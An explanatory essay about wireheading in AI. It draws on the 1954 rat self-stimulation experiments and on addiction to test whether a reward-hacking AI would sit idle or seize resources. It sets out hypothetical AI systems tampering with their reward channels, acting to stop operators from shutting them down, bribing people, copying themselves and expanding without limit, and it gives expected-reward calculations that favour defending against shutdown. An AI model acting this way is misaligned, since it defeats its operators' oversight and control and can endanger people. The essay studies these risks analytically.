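# Rat self-stimulation and drug addiction as arguments about wireheading AI

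## The rat, the addict and two predictions about AI

In artificial intelligence (AI), wireheading means getting reward by acting directly on whatever produces or records it, without doing what the designers meant the reward to encourage. For example, a robot that earns points for a clean kitchen wireheads if it writes a high score into its own memory and leaves the kitchen dirty. The idea goes back to experiments in the 1950s in which rats pressed a lever to send electric current into their own brains, which psychologists call intracranial self-stimulation. People who write about wireheading in AI often cite these rats, as well as drug addicts.

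People draw opposite conclusions about AI from the self-stimulating rat. Some focus on the fact that the rat does nothing except press its lever, and infer that a machine in control of its own reward would lose interest in the world and so be harmless. Others focus on how the rat keeps working for stimulation until it physically can't continue. They infer that a powerful machine would be dangerous because it would take whatever it needed to keep its reward coming. AISafety.info, a site that publishes introductory articles on AI safety, says wireheading could be benign if the AI simply stopped doing anything, but a problem if a powerful AI acted to make sure that nobody interrupted it.

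### The 1954 experiment

The discovery was an accident. In the autumn of 1953 James Olds, a young researcher from Harvard, came to McGill University in Montreal, where Peter Milner, a doctoral student, taught him to implant electrodes in rats. Milner recalls in his memoir, *Peter M. Milner*, that Olds was aiming for the reticular activating system, a part of the brainstem involved in arousal. As the rat wandered on a bench, Olds stimulated it with a handheld switch and noticed that it sniffed around the place where the current had come on, and went back there if he moved it away. Milner was sceptical, because when he had stimulated the reticular system before, rats had avoided the places where it happened. He said he would believe Olds if the rat would work for the current in a Skinner box, a chamber in which an animal operates a lever to get a reward. The department did not own one, so Milner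 built one, and the rat quickly passed the test. An X-ray then showed that the electrode had missed its target and ended up near the septal area, a region above the hypothalamus.

For the paper that followed, Olds and Milner's *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (1954), the two men put electrodes into 15 rats, at various sites. A lead hung from the ceiling of the box so that the animal could move freely, and a press on the lever closed the circuit. Each day the rat had three hours with the current on, followed by 30 minutes in which the lever did nothing. As NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*, a neuroscience blog post, explains, the experimenters divided the time into 30-second intervals and counted the share of intervals in which the rat pressed at least once. SimpleStudy's *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation*,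 a set of revision notes for school psychology, lists the results by site:

| Electrode site | Rats | Intervals with a response, current on | Intervals with a response, current off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Septal area | 4 | 75–92% | 6–21% |
| Mammillothalamic tract | 1 | 71% | 9% |
| Cingulate | 2 | 36–37% | 9–10% |
| Tegmentum | 2 | 2–77% | 1–81% |
| Hippocampus | 1 | 11% | 14% |
| Corpus callosum | 1 | 6% | 3% |
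| Caudate | 1 | 4% | 4% |
| Medial lemniscus | 1 | 0% | 4% |
| Medial geniculate | 2 | 0% | 21–31% |

Five of the 15 rats clearly fit the popular picture, four with septal electrodes and one with an electrode in the mammillothalamic tract. They pressed the lever through most of the session while it delivered current and largely stopped when it did not. At several other sites the current made little difference. The two rats with electrodes in the medial geniculate never pressed while the current was on but pressed occasionally when it was off, which suggests that they avoided the lever because they found the current unpleasant. According to Milner, Olds had designed large levers at floor level that a rat could hardly help stepping on, so that the experiment would detect avoidance as well as attraction. Olds and Milner still called the current's control over their septal rats "extreme" and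 thought it might exceed that of any reward previously tried on animals.

People usually repeat a different figure, 1,920 responses an hour, or about one every two seconds, which the historian Thomas Moynihan and the computational neuroscientist Anders Sandberg give in The Conversation. The percentages in the table don't measure the rate of pressing, since a rat that pressed exactly once in every half-minute would score 100% with only 120 presses an hour. The figure of 1,920 is also not typical of self-stimulating rats in general. *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, Olds's 1958 review of his later work, reported rates of about 200 an hour at the front of the forebrain, often around 5,000 in the posterior hypothalamus, and up to 7,000 at one site in the tegmentum. Rats whose pedal delivered nothing settled at about five presses an hour or fewer.

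In the apparatus that Olds described in 1958, each press of the pedal delivered at most half a second of current. If the rat held the pedal down longer, the current switched off, and the rat had to let go and press again. The enormous press counts are therefore partly a product of the equipment, since a minute of stimulation took at least 120 presses.

None of the rats died from pressing, though Olds and Milner killed them all afterwards to check the electrode positions under a microscope. AISafety.info says that some rats in such experiments pressed until they died of hunger or thirst, but that claim can only rest on later experiments. The 1954 procedure could hardly have caused such a death, because a session lasted three and a half hours and the rats ate and drank normally the rest of the time. According to SimpleStudy, they had no food or water in the box, so they never had to choose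 between pressing and eating or drinking. The experiment therefore shows how strongly current can hold a rat's behaviour when the box offers nothing else.

### Reward in a machine

The comparison with AI depends on a training method called reinforcement learning. A program, the agent, receives information about its situation, picks an action, and gets back a number, the reward. This cycle repeats, and training adjusts the agent so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. The designers choose the rule that determines the reward, and they try to choose one that gives more reward when the agent does what they want.

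What counts is usually the total over time, with later rewards worth somewhat less. If the rewards are r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, the total is

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that says how much a reward one step later is worth compared with the same reward now. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 10. With 0.99 it adds up to 100, and the distant future carries much more of the weight. A reward maximizer is an agent that chooses whatever actions it expects to bring the most total reward over time. Training a program with rewards does not by definition produce a reward maximizer, though much of the argument about wireheading concerns agents of this kind.

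The reward also has to reach the agent through some physical route, called the reward channel, such as a sensor, a button that a supervisor presses, or a number in the computer's memory. An agent that can interfere with this channel can get the reward without doing the task. AISafety.info describes an imaginary counter in the agent's head that determines how satisfied it is. The agent is wireheaded when something tampers with the counter to raise it.

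Some writers use "wireheading" more broadly. Moynihan and Sandberg's main example is a program that two researchers trained in 2016 to play a boat-racing game. The program earned reward for picking up items along the course, and it learned to skid in an endless circle collecting them without finishing the race. Moynihan and Sandberg treat "wireheading", "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" as names for the same glitch. But the program never interfered with its reward channel. Its designers had picked a poor measure of racing, and it did very well by that measure. The rat fits the narrow sense better. Olds thought the current excited the same cells that normally respond to food or sex, in which case pressing the lever gave the rat the effect of a meal without any food.

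### How the rat got into AI writing

Larry Niven coined the word "wirehead" in his 1969 science fiction story "Death by Ecstasy", in which a detective finds an old friend dead with a device plugged into his skull. The friend has apparently starved to death while using the device to send current to the pleasure centre of his brain. The word was therefore associated with death by neglect from the start, although the 1954 rats had not died that way.

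AI researchers applied the term "wireheading" to the rats retroactively. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, calls Olds and Milner's study "the original wireheading paper" and compares the rat to a reinforcement learning agent with access to a "delusion box", a device that Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau described in 2011. The rat pushes a bar that sends current to its reward centre. The agent takes an action, and the delusion box raises the reward that the agent observes. Hibbard considers this a "precise analogy", but only for agents that have a reward signal, since an agent without one has nothing that corresponds to the current.

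The comparison is a good account of how the rat and the agent each get their reward, but it doesn't cover what either does next. The disagreement about danger is entirely about what happens after the reward.

The idle prediction is that an AI in control of its own reward would stop acting on the world and so be harmless. The seizure prediction is that such an AI would take resources and remove threats to keep its reward coming. A drug addict can illustrate either prediction, the first when slumped in a stupor after a dose and the second when lying and stealing to get the next one. Moynihan and Sandberg suggest that an AI able to administer its own rewards might become a "super-junkie" but, unlike a human addict, might not be in a stupor at all. They cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's conjecture that such an agent could use all its abilities to protect its source of reward from disruption,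 including disruption by people.

### Testing an argument from the rat

An argument by analogy from a rat or an addict to an AI starts with a fact about the rat or addict, picks out a feature that the AI is supposed to share, and draws a conclusion about the AI from that feature. Each step can fail separately. The fact may be wrong, or true only under special conditions. The AI may lack the feature. Or it may have the feature but not behave as predicted, because it differs in some other way.

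The prediction one draws from the rat depends almost entirely on which feature of its behavior one picks. One feature is that the rat ignores everything else. As evidence, rats with electrodes in the septal area pressed the lever in up to 92% of the intervals. If a wireheaded AI shares this feature, it has no further use for factories, money or people, so the prediction is that it will sit idle.

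There is also evidence for "it will work without end for the next pulse". Olds recorded a rat with an electrode in its hypothalamus that pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, then resumed at the same rate. In *Continuous opportunity for reinforcing brain stimulation* (Valenstein and Beer, 1964), one rat averaged 29.2 presses a minute over 20 days. Olds also built a box with a lever at each end and an electrified grid between them. After three stimulations at one lever, the rat had to cross the grid to get three more at the other, and the shock grew stronger until it refused to cross. Well-fed rats put up with far more pain for brain stimulation than rats that had gone 24 hours without food would accept for a meal. Rats also learned the way through a maze with the pedal at the end, taking more than 100 seconds on their first run of the first day and 12 seconds on their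 first run of the fourth. If a wireheaded AI shares this feature, it will learn how to get past whatever lies between it and its reward, and the seizure prediction looks plausible.

Both descriptions of the rat are fair, but they describe different boxes. When the lever was within easy reach, the rat stayed put and pressed it. When Olds put a painful grid in the way, the same drive led the rat to cross it. The rat's behavior alone therefore doesn't show which prediction is right. That depends on which box is more like the AI's situation, and so on whether the AI's supply of reward is secure and whether the AI can tell if it is.

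The location of the electrode also matters. Olds reported that a rat with a septal electrode pressed the lever about 1,000 times a day, whether it had access for one hour or all 24. He took this as real satiation, which he did not find in rats with hypothalamic electrodes. People can therefore cite his work as evidence of either satiation or insatiability, depending on which rats they choose.

The rat had to keep pressing because each press delivered so little current, but this might not be true of an AI. AISafety.info describes an AI that sets its reward directly to the maximum value. If one such change were permanent, the AI would not need to act again to get its reward. If the reward instead had to arrive at every step, as in the sum above, the AI would have a reason to keep it coming.

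The rat did not know that an experimenter could switch off the current. When the current stopped, the septal rats mostly stopped pressing. Bourgeois makes the same point about the 1954 animals in *A Report on the Techniques Developed for Chronic Implantation of Electrodes*, where he writes that they pressed at a high rate only when pressing brought stimulation. A capable AI might work out why its reward had stopped and who had stopped it. The seizure prediction requires an agent that can do this, and no fact about rats shows that an AI could. Bostrom assumes that the machine is intelligent enough, so his conjecture does not depend on the rat experiments.

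## Arguments that a wireheaded AI would sit idle

The best-known version of this argument is a joke that doesn't mention rats or addicts. In 2018 the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach wrote on Twitter that no superintelligent AI would "bother with a task that is harder than hacking its reward function", the rule that turns events into reward. He called this the Lebowski theorem, after *The Big Lebowski*, a film comedy about a man who avoids effort wherever he can. *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence*, a post on Jason Kottke's blog, presents the joke as an answer to Bostrom's paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to have as many paperclips as possible and which therefore turns the Earth and then parts of space into factories. If Bach is right, such an AI would tamper with its own reward instead, because that is much easier.

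Bach offered no proof, but others have since explained the reasoning. *The Lebowski Theorem*, a forum post from a series that tries to read arguments against AI catastrophe charitably, gives the example of an AI rewarded when its camera sees people smile. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, had argued that such an AI might fill space with microscopic smiley faces. Someone who agrees with Bach would reply that the AI has quicker options. It could feed its camera a stream of smiley pictures, raise the counter that records smiles, or rewrite the reward function to always return the largest number the computer can store.

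Written out in full, the idle prediction has six premises:

1. The AI chooses whatever it expects to bring the most reward. (This is an assumption about the AI's design.)
2. A very capable AI could set its own reward directly. (This is an assumption about its abilities.)
3. Setting the reward directly is easier than any large project in the outside world. (This compares two courses of action.)
4. The AI takes the easier course. (This assumes that agents minimise effort.)
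5. Once its reward is as high as it can go, the AI stops acting. (This is where people bring in biology, usually the rat at its lever or the addict in a stupor.)
6. An AI that has stopped acting does no harm. (This is an assumption about how much people depend on the AI.)

Bach's joke covers only the first four, which explain why an AI would choose to tamper with its reward rather than build paperclip factories, but not what it would do afterwards.

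### The assumption that the AI avoids effort

A commenter on *The Lebowski Theorem* called "bother" and "harder" strange words to use and asked whether the argument assumes a lazy AI. The commenter also pointed out that many people pursue goals far harder than obtaining large amounts of psychoactive drugs. Turchin and Denkenberger (2018) worry a great deal about new forms of addiction, but they also say in *Wireheading as a Possible Contributor to Civilizational Decline* that most people never try hard drugs, although they know about them and could obtain them.

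A defender of Bach could answer that people avoid drugs because they foresee the damage to their health, and that an AI with an altered counter might suffer no such damage. That may be right, but then the AI tampers because tampering is safe and takes little effort, and the difficulty of the alternative is no longer enough to determine whether it tampers.

The rat experiments don't support the premise about minimising effort either. The rats in the 1954 box had no harder-to-get reward to turn down, and the rats that later crossed Olds's electrified grid to reach the stimulation were not minimising effort.

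The idea of the lazy machine is much older than Bach's joke. Kottke's post quotes a passage about an imaginary history of computing from *The Futurological Congress*, a 1971 novel by the Polish science fiction writer Stanisław Lem. In this history, simple machines do what people tell them, while clever ones first work out whether it is easier to do the task or to get out of it, and some pretend to be stupid so that people will leave them in peace. Lem's narrator reasons that true intelligence requires the freedom to choose. That freedom might explain why a machine could refuse to work, but it doesn't explain why the machine would prefer rest to anything else.

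This step of the argument doesn't need to assume that the AI is lazy. *The Lebowski Theorem* describes tampering as faster and less risky than conquest, and both speed and risk matter to a reward maximizer. Suppose an AI with a discount factor of 0.99 can give itself the maximum reward of 1 at every step, starting now. The discounted total is 100. Suppose it could instead spend 100 steps taking over the world's factories, earn nothing during that time, and then receive the same reward of 1 at every step. The delay multiplies the total by 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, so this plan is worth about 37. If the plan also has an even chance of failing completely, it is worth about 18. The AI tampers with its reward because that gives it a higher expected total.

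However, the same calculation undermines the claim that the AI would then stop, because it includes no penalty for effort. If a further action makes the AI's future reward even slightly more secure, it raises the expected total, and the AI will take it however much work it requires. For example, an AI whose operators can still switch it off could make its reward more secure by preventing them from doing so. The designers could try to make the AI lazy by subtracting a small amount from its reward each time it acts, but an AI that can rewrite its reward function could remove that penalty too.

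Some of the supposedly easy shortcuts would require the AI to do more than sit idle. *The Lebowski Theorem* includes among its examples bribing a human to change the AI's source code and making a copy of the AI with an easier reward function. An AI that bribes people is acting on the world, though on a much smaller scale than the paperclip maximizer.

### From full reward to stupor

Kottke's post extends Bach's joke by comparing wireheading to intoxication. He suggests that the paperclip maximizer would "self-medicate" until it no longer cared about paperclips, then do the machine equivalent of sitting on a beach drinking piña coladas. This confuses setting a reward counter to its maximum with deleting a goal. An AI that deleted its goal might well do nothing, because it would have no basis for choosing actions, but a reward maximizer has no reason to delete its goal, since doing so would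 not bring it any reward. After setting its counter to the maximum, it would still choose actions by their effect on the counter.

Turchin and Denkenberger, whose paper is mainly about people, base their version of the argument on human addiction. They argue that some ways of triggering the brain's reward system incapacitate the user, and that cheaper and stronger ones might lead many people to give up work, children and care for their own health. They then apply the idea to a future AI that acts as a world government. They write that such an AI could suddenly wirehead itself and halt because it had found a way to maximize its reward without doing useful work.

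The biology behind this step is weak. In their introduction, Turchin and Denkenberger cite the 1954 experiment as evidence that rats press a lever for cocaine until they starve, but those rats were pressing for electric current. They later say that Olds and Milner did not measure starvation. Their description of the addict also changes. In a passage about crimes that people commit during withdrawal, they compare the addict to Bostrom's paperclip maximizer, the machine that the idle prediction is supposed to rule out.

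Turchin and Denkenberger also think that a halted AI could do harm. If an AI ran much of the world's machinery and then went idle, the robotic systems it controlled, such as medical implants, home robots and transport, would probably stop or malfunction. The harm would come from people's dependence on the AI, so the prediction that it would sit idle is most reassuring if the AI wireheads before anyone relies on it.

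In *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (2014), Yampolskiy reports that some people hold a more modest view, that any system able to understand and change itself would obtain its reward directly and stop doing anything useful for us. If so, he writes, there would be no reason to spend money on building such machines. A useless AI could still be harmful, however, and Yampolskiy lists this belief alongside scenarios in which an AI kills people to protect its reward. He also describes a program that can change how many points each action earns. It might raise an action's value from one point to 10, then to 1,000,000, and eventually spend all its time making such changes, which would make it useless to its owner but not idle.

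Yampolskiy also quotes an anonymous description of a civilisation of wireheads who spend all day "blissing out" while robots feed and maintain them. These wireheads can be idle because the robots keep them alive, as the experimenters did for the rats. A wireheaded AI would need electricity and working hardware, and if it could tell that these might fail, it would have a reason to look after them.

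One could defend the prediction that a wireheaded AI would sit idle by supposing that the AI tampers with its beliefs as well as its reward. If it made itself certain that it would survive, it would see nothing to guard against. But the AI would have to evaluate this change beforehand, using its current beliefs, and it would expect no additional reward from false confidence, which does nothing to keep the power on. An AI might still damage its forecasting by accident if it altered parts of its program without understanding what they did.

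The forum question *Artificial intelligence wireheading* asks why a superintelligent agent wouldn't simply increase its own reward number. The questioner suspects that advanced AI would usually "brick" itself, meaning it would stop responding to commands and take no interest in anything else. The questioner thinks this is common sense but assumes that someone among the thousands of smart people working on the problem must have considered the idea and rejected it. The question mentions biology only in a brief comparison with stimulating the pleasure circuits of a human brain.

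### Eurisko

One real program behaved roughly as a wireheaded AI would if it sat idle. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, developed Eurisko in the late 1970s and early 1980s to make discoveries in several fields, including number theory and chip design. Lenat explains in *EURISKO* (1983) that the program stored each concept as a record with labelled slots. One slot, called Worth, rated the concept's value with a number between 0 and 1,000. For instance, when Eurisko designed fleets for a spaceship war game, energy guns started with a Worth of 500. This eventually fell to 100 because simulated battles showed that ships could carry enough armour to be safe from them.

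Eurisko stored its own rules of thumb in the same format as the things it worked on, so it could rate and modify both. Johnson (1984) reports in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* that Lenat left the program running on his office computer every night. In the morning he read the results, encouraged the most promising ideas and weeded out mistakes.

Lenat often came in to find his program Eurisko in a state he described as "dead". According to his explanation, which Yampolskiy quotes, Eurisko had changed its rules of judgment during the night so that making no errors counted as much as making productive discoveries. It could then meet its new standard by doing nothing until morning, because an idle program makes no errors. Lenat writes of the program deciding to commit suicide, but the mechanism he describes involves neither despair nor pleasure.

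The story shows that a program able to change its own standards can end up with one that inactivity satisfies, even if its designer didn't intend this. It doesn't show that tampering generally leads to inactivity. The program became inactive because of the particular standard it had adopted, and another case of tampering in Eurisko led to continued activity. Johnson reports that Lenat once noticed a new rule whose Worth kept rising although it did no useful work. The rule kept searching for the concepts with the highest Worth and entering its own name as their creator, so it was credited with other rules' discoveries.

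Eurisko also differed from the AI that is predicted to sit idle. It kept lists of rated tasks and worked on the one with the highest current rating, rather than choosing actions by adding up the reward it expected over the future. Nothing threatened its score during the night, so the story isn't evidence of what a program would do to defend a score. The story may even be more about faulty software than about reward. Lenat writes that he had hoped Eurisko would usefully modify the code that controlled it, but that this had always resulted in bugs.

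According to Yampolskiy, Lenat solved the problem of the dead program by separating the reward function's code from the code that Eurisko could change. Eurisko could also be very productive. It ran some 10,000 simulated battles to design the fleet that won the war game's national tournament in 1981, and it won again under new rules in 1982. Lenat claimed about 60% of the credit for himself.

### Wireheading as a limit on intelligence

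An AI that wireheads early enough might never become powerful. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) raise this possibility in a footnote to *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*. The chapter begins by arguing that a self-improving AI could become too powerful for humans to stop, with disastrous results if its goals differed from ours. The footnote makes an exception for the reinforcement learning agents of the time, whose only goal was to maximize expected reward. Muehlhauser and Helm write that such an agent might wirehead and might never become superintelligent, because it "does not model itself" and so can't protect or improve its own hardware.

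Muehlhauser and Helm expect the agent in their footnote to stay weak because it doesn't know enough about itself, not because of laziness or bliss. This is hard to reconcile with the Lebowski theorem, because Bach's AI has to understand its own workings well enough to find and change its reward function, while the agent in the footnote has no model of itself. If a later agent did have one, the footnote would give no reason to expect it to stay weak. Muehlhauser and Helm are mainly worried about a different design, an AI whose utility function assigns value to states of the world, such as the number of paperclips that exist.

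Easy tampering might also limit how dangerous AI systems become. If AI capabilities grow gradually, AI systems will probably be able to tamper with their reward before they can take over the world. Once an AI can tamper, it gains nothing from becoming more intelligent, so its development stalls while it is still fairly weak. Researchers who protect the reward channel, or who train AI systems to have no interest in tampering, might remove this limit. A moderate amount of safety research could then be more dangerous than almost none, because it would let AI systems develop past the point where they would otherwise have stalled, without making them safe.

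However, developers have strong reasons to prevent wireheading even if they care nothing about safety. They build AI systems to get work done, and an idle system does no work. They will secure the reward channel or try another design, much as Lenat did, and each new attempt favours systems that don't stall. *Artificial intelligence wireheading* predicts that developers will need special safeguards to get AI past a certain point. It adds that these safeguards would become weaker as the AI became more intelligent, until the AI broke through them and stalled after all. But by then it would be much more capable than the AI that first stalled, and whether it was harmless would depend entirely on whether it stopped once it had its reward.

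People have applied the same reasoning to alien civilisations. The Fermi paradox is the puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens in a universe that seems large and old enough to have produced them. In a comment on *The Lebowski Theorem*, Turchin says he first met Bach's idea as a solution to this puzzle, in which all advanced civilisations or their AIs wirehead themselves. He isn't convinced, because if most members of a large civilisation wirehead, natural selection will still act on the rest, and eventually the only survivors will be those who can explore space without wireheading. Turchin and Denkenberger similarly suggest that wild animals may be unable to trigger their own reward systems because the species that could do so died out.

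Selection is a serious problem for both the safety valve and the alien version, because each holds only if wireheading stops nearly every AI project or civilisation. One civilisation that avoided it could spread through the galaxy and become visible. The safety valve fails if a single AI project gets past the stage at which the others stalled.

### Firm goals and hard alignment

According to *The Lebowski Theorem*, most researchers in alignment, the problem of giving an AI the goals its designers intend, have rejected Bach's claim. One reply, Hein de Haan's *Refutation of The Lebowski Theorem of Artificial Superintelligence* in Towards Data Science, starts from a paperclip maximizer whose reward function gives higher rewards for more paperclips in the universe. That description can be read in two ways. If the AI's goal concerns the paperclips themselves, it gains nothing by changing its paperclip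 counter, since that doesn't add any paperclips. If its goal is the number the counter produces, changing the counter achieves it. Bach's argument requires the second reading. Those who reject his argument usually adopt the first, as the AI researcher Steve Omohundro does with his imaginary chess machine, whose goal is to win games and not merely to record wins.

*The Lebowski Theorem* offers two replies on Bach's behalf. The first is that humans are projecting their own attitudes onto the machine. An AI might understand that its designers wanted real victories at chess and still not care, because they tied its reward to the counter. The second is that Bach's critics seem inconsistent. They say that alignment is extremely hard and that we should expect an AI to misunderstand what we want, yet they also expect the chess machine to understand the true meaning of winning so well that it refuses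 every way of cheating. If designers can make a machine understand chess that well, it is odd that they can't also get it to understand "don't endanger humanity".

The post then attributes an answer to the other side, which is that designers may well succeed in building safeguards into an AI's goals, but they will have many chances to get this wrong, and a single failure could be catastrophic. This explains why one might worry about alignment even if it is possible, but not why the chess machine should be so resistant to cheating.

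A commenter gives a better answer by doubting that the machine would have the right goal. It might instead acquire a goal that was merely correlated with reward during training, and end up filling the universe with chess boards piled high with microscopic pieces. This removes most of the oddity, because an AI can be as firmly committed to a goal nobody intended as to the intended one. Alignment is hard because designers have to get the content of the goal right. The reply does not rebut Bach's argument for an AI that ends up with reward itself as its goal.

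Turchin suggests that even an AI that refuses to wirehead could end up idle, because it would still look for the easiest way to achieve its goal that it didn't regard as cheating. A paperclip maximizer might conclude that an infinite universe already contains infinitely many paperclips, and stop there. Another commenter turned this into a revised Lebowski theorem, in which the AI hacks its reward in a way that it doesn't perceive as hacking. Designers could forbid each shortcut as they thought of it, but Turchin doubts that they would ever know when the list was complete. The revised theorem doesn't guarantee an idle AI, though, since the result depends on which loophole is easiest. An AI that settles on making microscopic chess pieces, for example, would need a great deal of matter.

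## Arguments that a wireheaded AI would seize resources

An AI whose only aim is to keep one number at its maximum has a less obvious need for more resources than one that wants to fill space with chess pieces. In the best-known argument that it would still want them, Bostrom says it could always use more resources to make its supply of reward a little more secure (*Superintelligence*, 2014, chapter "Is the Default Outcome Doom?").

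### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom imagines an AI that maximizes reward. As long as people can control it, it gets reward by pleasing them. Once nobody can stop it, it can get more by seizing the mechanism that delivers the reward and holding the signal at its maximum. Bostrom calls this power a "decisive strategic advantage", and his conclusion applies only to AIs that have it.

He then considers the prediction that the AI would be idle, behaving "rather like a heroin addict". He replies that even an addict takes steps to secure the next supply. Similarly, an AI that has its maximum reward today still has to secure tomorrow's reward.

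The reply about the junkie takes up one sentence. The rest of the argument goes like this:

1. The AI values nothing except its reward signal.
2. Holding the signal at its maximum may take very little time or computing power, which leaves the AI's other abilities free.
3. The AI has a reason to use those abilities for anything that strengthens the signal, prolongs it or makes an interruption less likely.
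4. More resources nearly always help with this. The AI could add another backup system, for example, and if it ran out of ideas it could build more computers to search for dangers it had overlooked.
5. The AI has no other use for the resources, so it keeps acquiring them as long as it expects any benefit at all.

Bostrom concludes that a wireheaded AI with a decisive strategic advantage would expand without limit, even though wireheading looks like a self-limiting goal. He calls this "infrastructure profusion", meaning that the AI turns much of the reachable universe into equipment that serves its goal. The AI could harm people without being hostile to them. The philosopher John Danaher, summarizing the argument for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, explains that people either are made of resources the AI could use or depend on such resources to live.

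In a note to the chapter, Bostrom allows that some kinds of reinforcement learning might safely incapacitate an AI when it discovers wireheading. The prediction that a wireheaded AI would sit idle could therefore be right about some designs. But he argues that designers shouldn't count on this, because it could easily go wrong for reasons they hadn't foreseen.

Giving the AI a more modest goal doesn't obviously help. Bostrom points out that a sensible AI told to make at least a million paperclips would never be completely certain that it had made them, since its senses or memory could be wrong, so it would keep making more just in case. An AI told to make exactly a million has a reason to stop there, but it can still keep recounting and inspecting them, and build computers to look for mistakes in its reasoning. Similarly, an AI whose reward has a fixed maximum can't get more reward per day,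 but it can never be sure that the reward will keep coming.

Bostrom also considers an AI that stops searching as soon as it finds a plan with, say, a 95% chance of success. That plan need not be modest, because the AI might think of taking over everything first, and a takeover would also meet the threshold.

Some commenters on *Superintelligence 12*, a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, reject the idea of a machine that maximizes anything. One argues that an intelligent machine would settle for what is good enough, as people do. Another doubts that anyone would pay the electricity bill for a machine that never stopped optimizing. An unpaid bill would stop an AI that depended on its owners for power, but Bostrom is writing about an AI that has escaped their control. The commenters are right, though, that his conclusion depends on somebody building a maximizer.

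### The same conclusion without the addict

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, had already argued, without drawing on rats or addicts, that a very wide range of goals would lead a powerful AI to acquire resources without limit. One of his examples is an AI that cares only about what happens in a small region of space, such as its home planet. The AI would still have a reason to collect resources from elsewhere, to defend the region and to calculate how best to use what was inside it. This reasoning would also apply to a wireheaded AI that cares only about its reward counter, which occupies a very small region of space.

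Bostrom also explains why the AI might seek more resources even when each addition brings so little benefit. Once it could build a self-replicating spacecraft, a single launch would be enough to settle a large part of the observable universe. Expansion would then take so little effort that even a tiny gain in security could justify it. He adds that expansion may not be worthwhile for an AI that lacks such technology or faces rivals of similar power.

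Omohundro (2008) makes a related argument about his chess machine. He predicts that, unless its designers are very careful, it will resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. He attributes this behavior to the nature of goal-driven systems. He also expects the machine to refuse to wirehead, so in his view an AI could seize resources without tampering with its reward.

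Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives". Bostrom thinks the word is misleading because it suggests a psychological tug that people feel and sometimes resist. Most people have good reasons to fill out their tax returns, he writes, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. This is also the main difference between the AI in Bostrom's argument and an addict, who seeks the next dose because of a craving. The AI protects its reward because it has calculated that this will bring more reward, and it would do so even if it felt nothing.

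The difference matters for an objection by the psychologist Steven Pinker, quoted in *Superintelligence 12*. Pinker says people who fear AI are projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence, and that being smart is not the same as wanting something. Bostrom agrees that intelligence doesn't determine what an agent wants. He assumes only that the AI has some goal and chooses the actions that best serve it. Pinker's objection would be a good reply to someone who thought an AI would crave reward as an addict craves heroin, or would enjoy dominating people.

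Danaher's summary for IEET relies more on the comparison with addicts than the original does. Danaher writes that the AI "becomes like a junkie", that junkies often put a great deal of time, effort and ingenuity into getting their fix, and that a superintelligent AI could do the same. This comparison supports only the claim that an agent can be obsessed with a reward and still plan to get more of it. It can't explain why an AI would take everything, because heroin addicts don't try to gain control of all the world's poppy fields. The explanation is that a maximizer always prefers a slightly more secure supply, however secure its supply already is.

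### How patience changes the result

Whether a maximizer would defend its reward depends on how much it values the future. Suppose an AI controls its reward and receives 1 unit each day it keeps running. Each day there is a 1% chance that something, such as a power failure or a worried engineer, shuts it down for good. The AI can accept this risk, or it can spend 30 days building defences, during which it receives no reward and runs the same risk. After that, the daily risk falls to 0.01%.

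If γ is the daily discount factor, the expected total from sitting idle is

1 + 0.99γ + (0.99γ)² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.99γ)

and the expected total from defending is

(0.99γ)³⁰ / (1 − 0.9999γ).

The top of the second fraction accounts for the 30-day delay and for the chance that the AI doesn't survive it. The bottom accounts for the lower risk afterwards. The results for three discount factors are:

| Daily discount factor | Delay that halves the value of a reward | Value of idling | Value of defending |
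|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9999 | 19 years | 99 | 3,690 |
| 0.989 | 9 weeks | 48 | 48 |
| 0.9 | about a week | 9.2 | 0.3 |

The patient AI in the top row does about 37 times better by defending, even though it has a 26% chance of being shut down before it finishes. The impatient AI in the bottom row does about 30 times better by sitting idle. The two AIs differ only in how much they care about later rewards. They have the same reward, abilities and enemies, and neither is more like an addict in how much it wants its reward.

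People with addictions tend to value delayed rewards much less than other people do, so they are an awkward example of how an AI that plans decades ahead would behave. An AI that valued delayed rewards as little as they do would belong near the bottom of the table.

Bostrom says in a footnote that an impatient AI, one with a "very high discount rate" (a low discount factor), might not develop a technology. *Superintelligence 12* also lists short time horizons, aversion to risk and goals that take few resources to achieve among the features that should make long-term investments less attractive.

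However, impatience protects people only if defending requires the AI to give up some reward. Bostrom claims that the AI may be able to enjoy its full reward while it works on other things. If the AI in the example received its daily reward during the 30 days of building, defending would be worth slightly more than idling even with a discount factor of 0.9 (about 9.20 versus 9.17), so a maximizer would still defend.

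Whether the AI ever stops building defences also depends on how much reward it loses while building them. Suppose the patient AI has finished its first defences, and each further 30 days without reward would divide the remaining risk by ten. It would build three more rounds and stop at a daily risk of one in ten million, because it would lose more reward in another month of building than it would expect to lose from the remaining risk. If it could build without losing any reward or taking any new risk, it would have no reason to stop. Bostrom states this condition for an AI that wants to make just 32 paperclips, which he says could go on acquiring resources forever, to check and recheck its work, if doing so had no relevant downside.

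Bostrom argues that discounting would not eventually end the expansion. Resources that arrive in the distant future count for almost nothing now, but the resources spent to get them would also be spent in the distant future, so their value shrinks by the same factor. For instance, if launching a spacecraft in 100 million years would gain more than it used up by the standards of that time, discounting both amounts back to today doesn't change which is larger.

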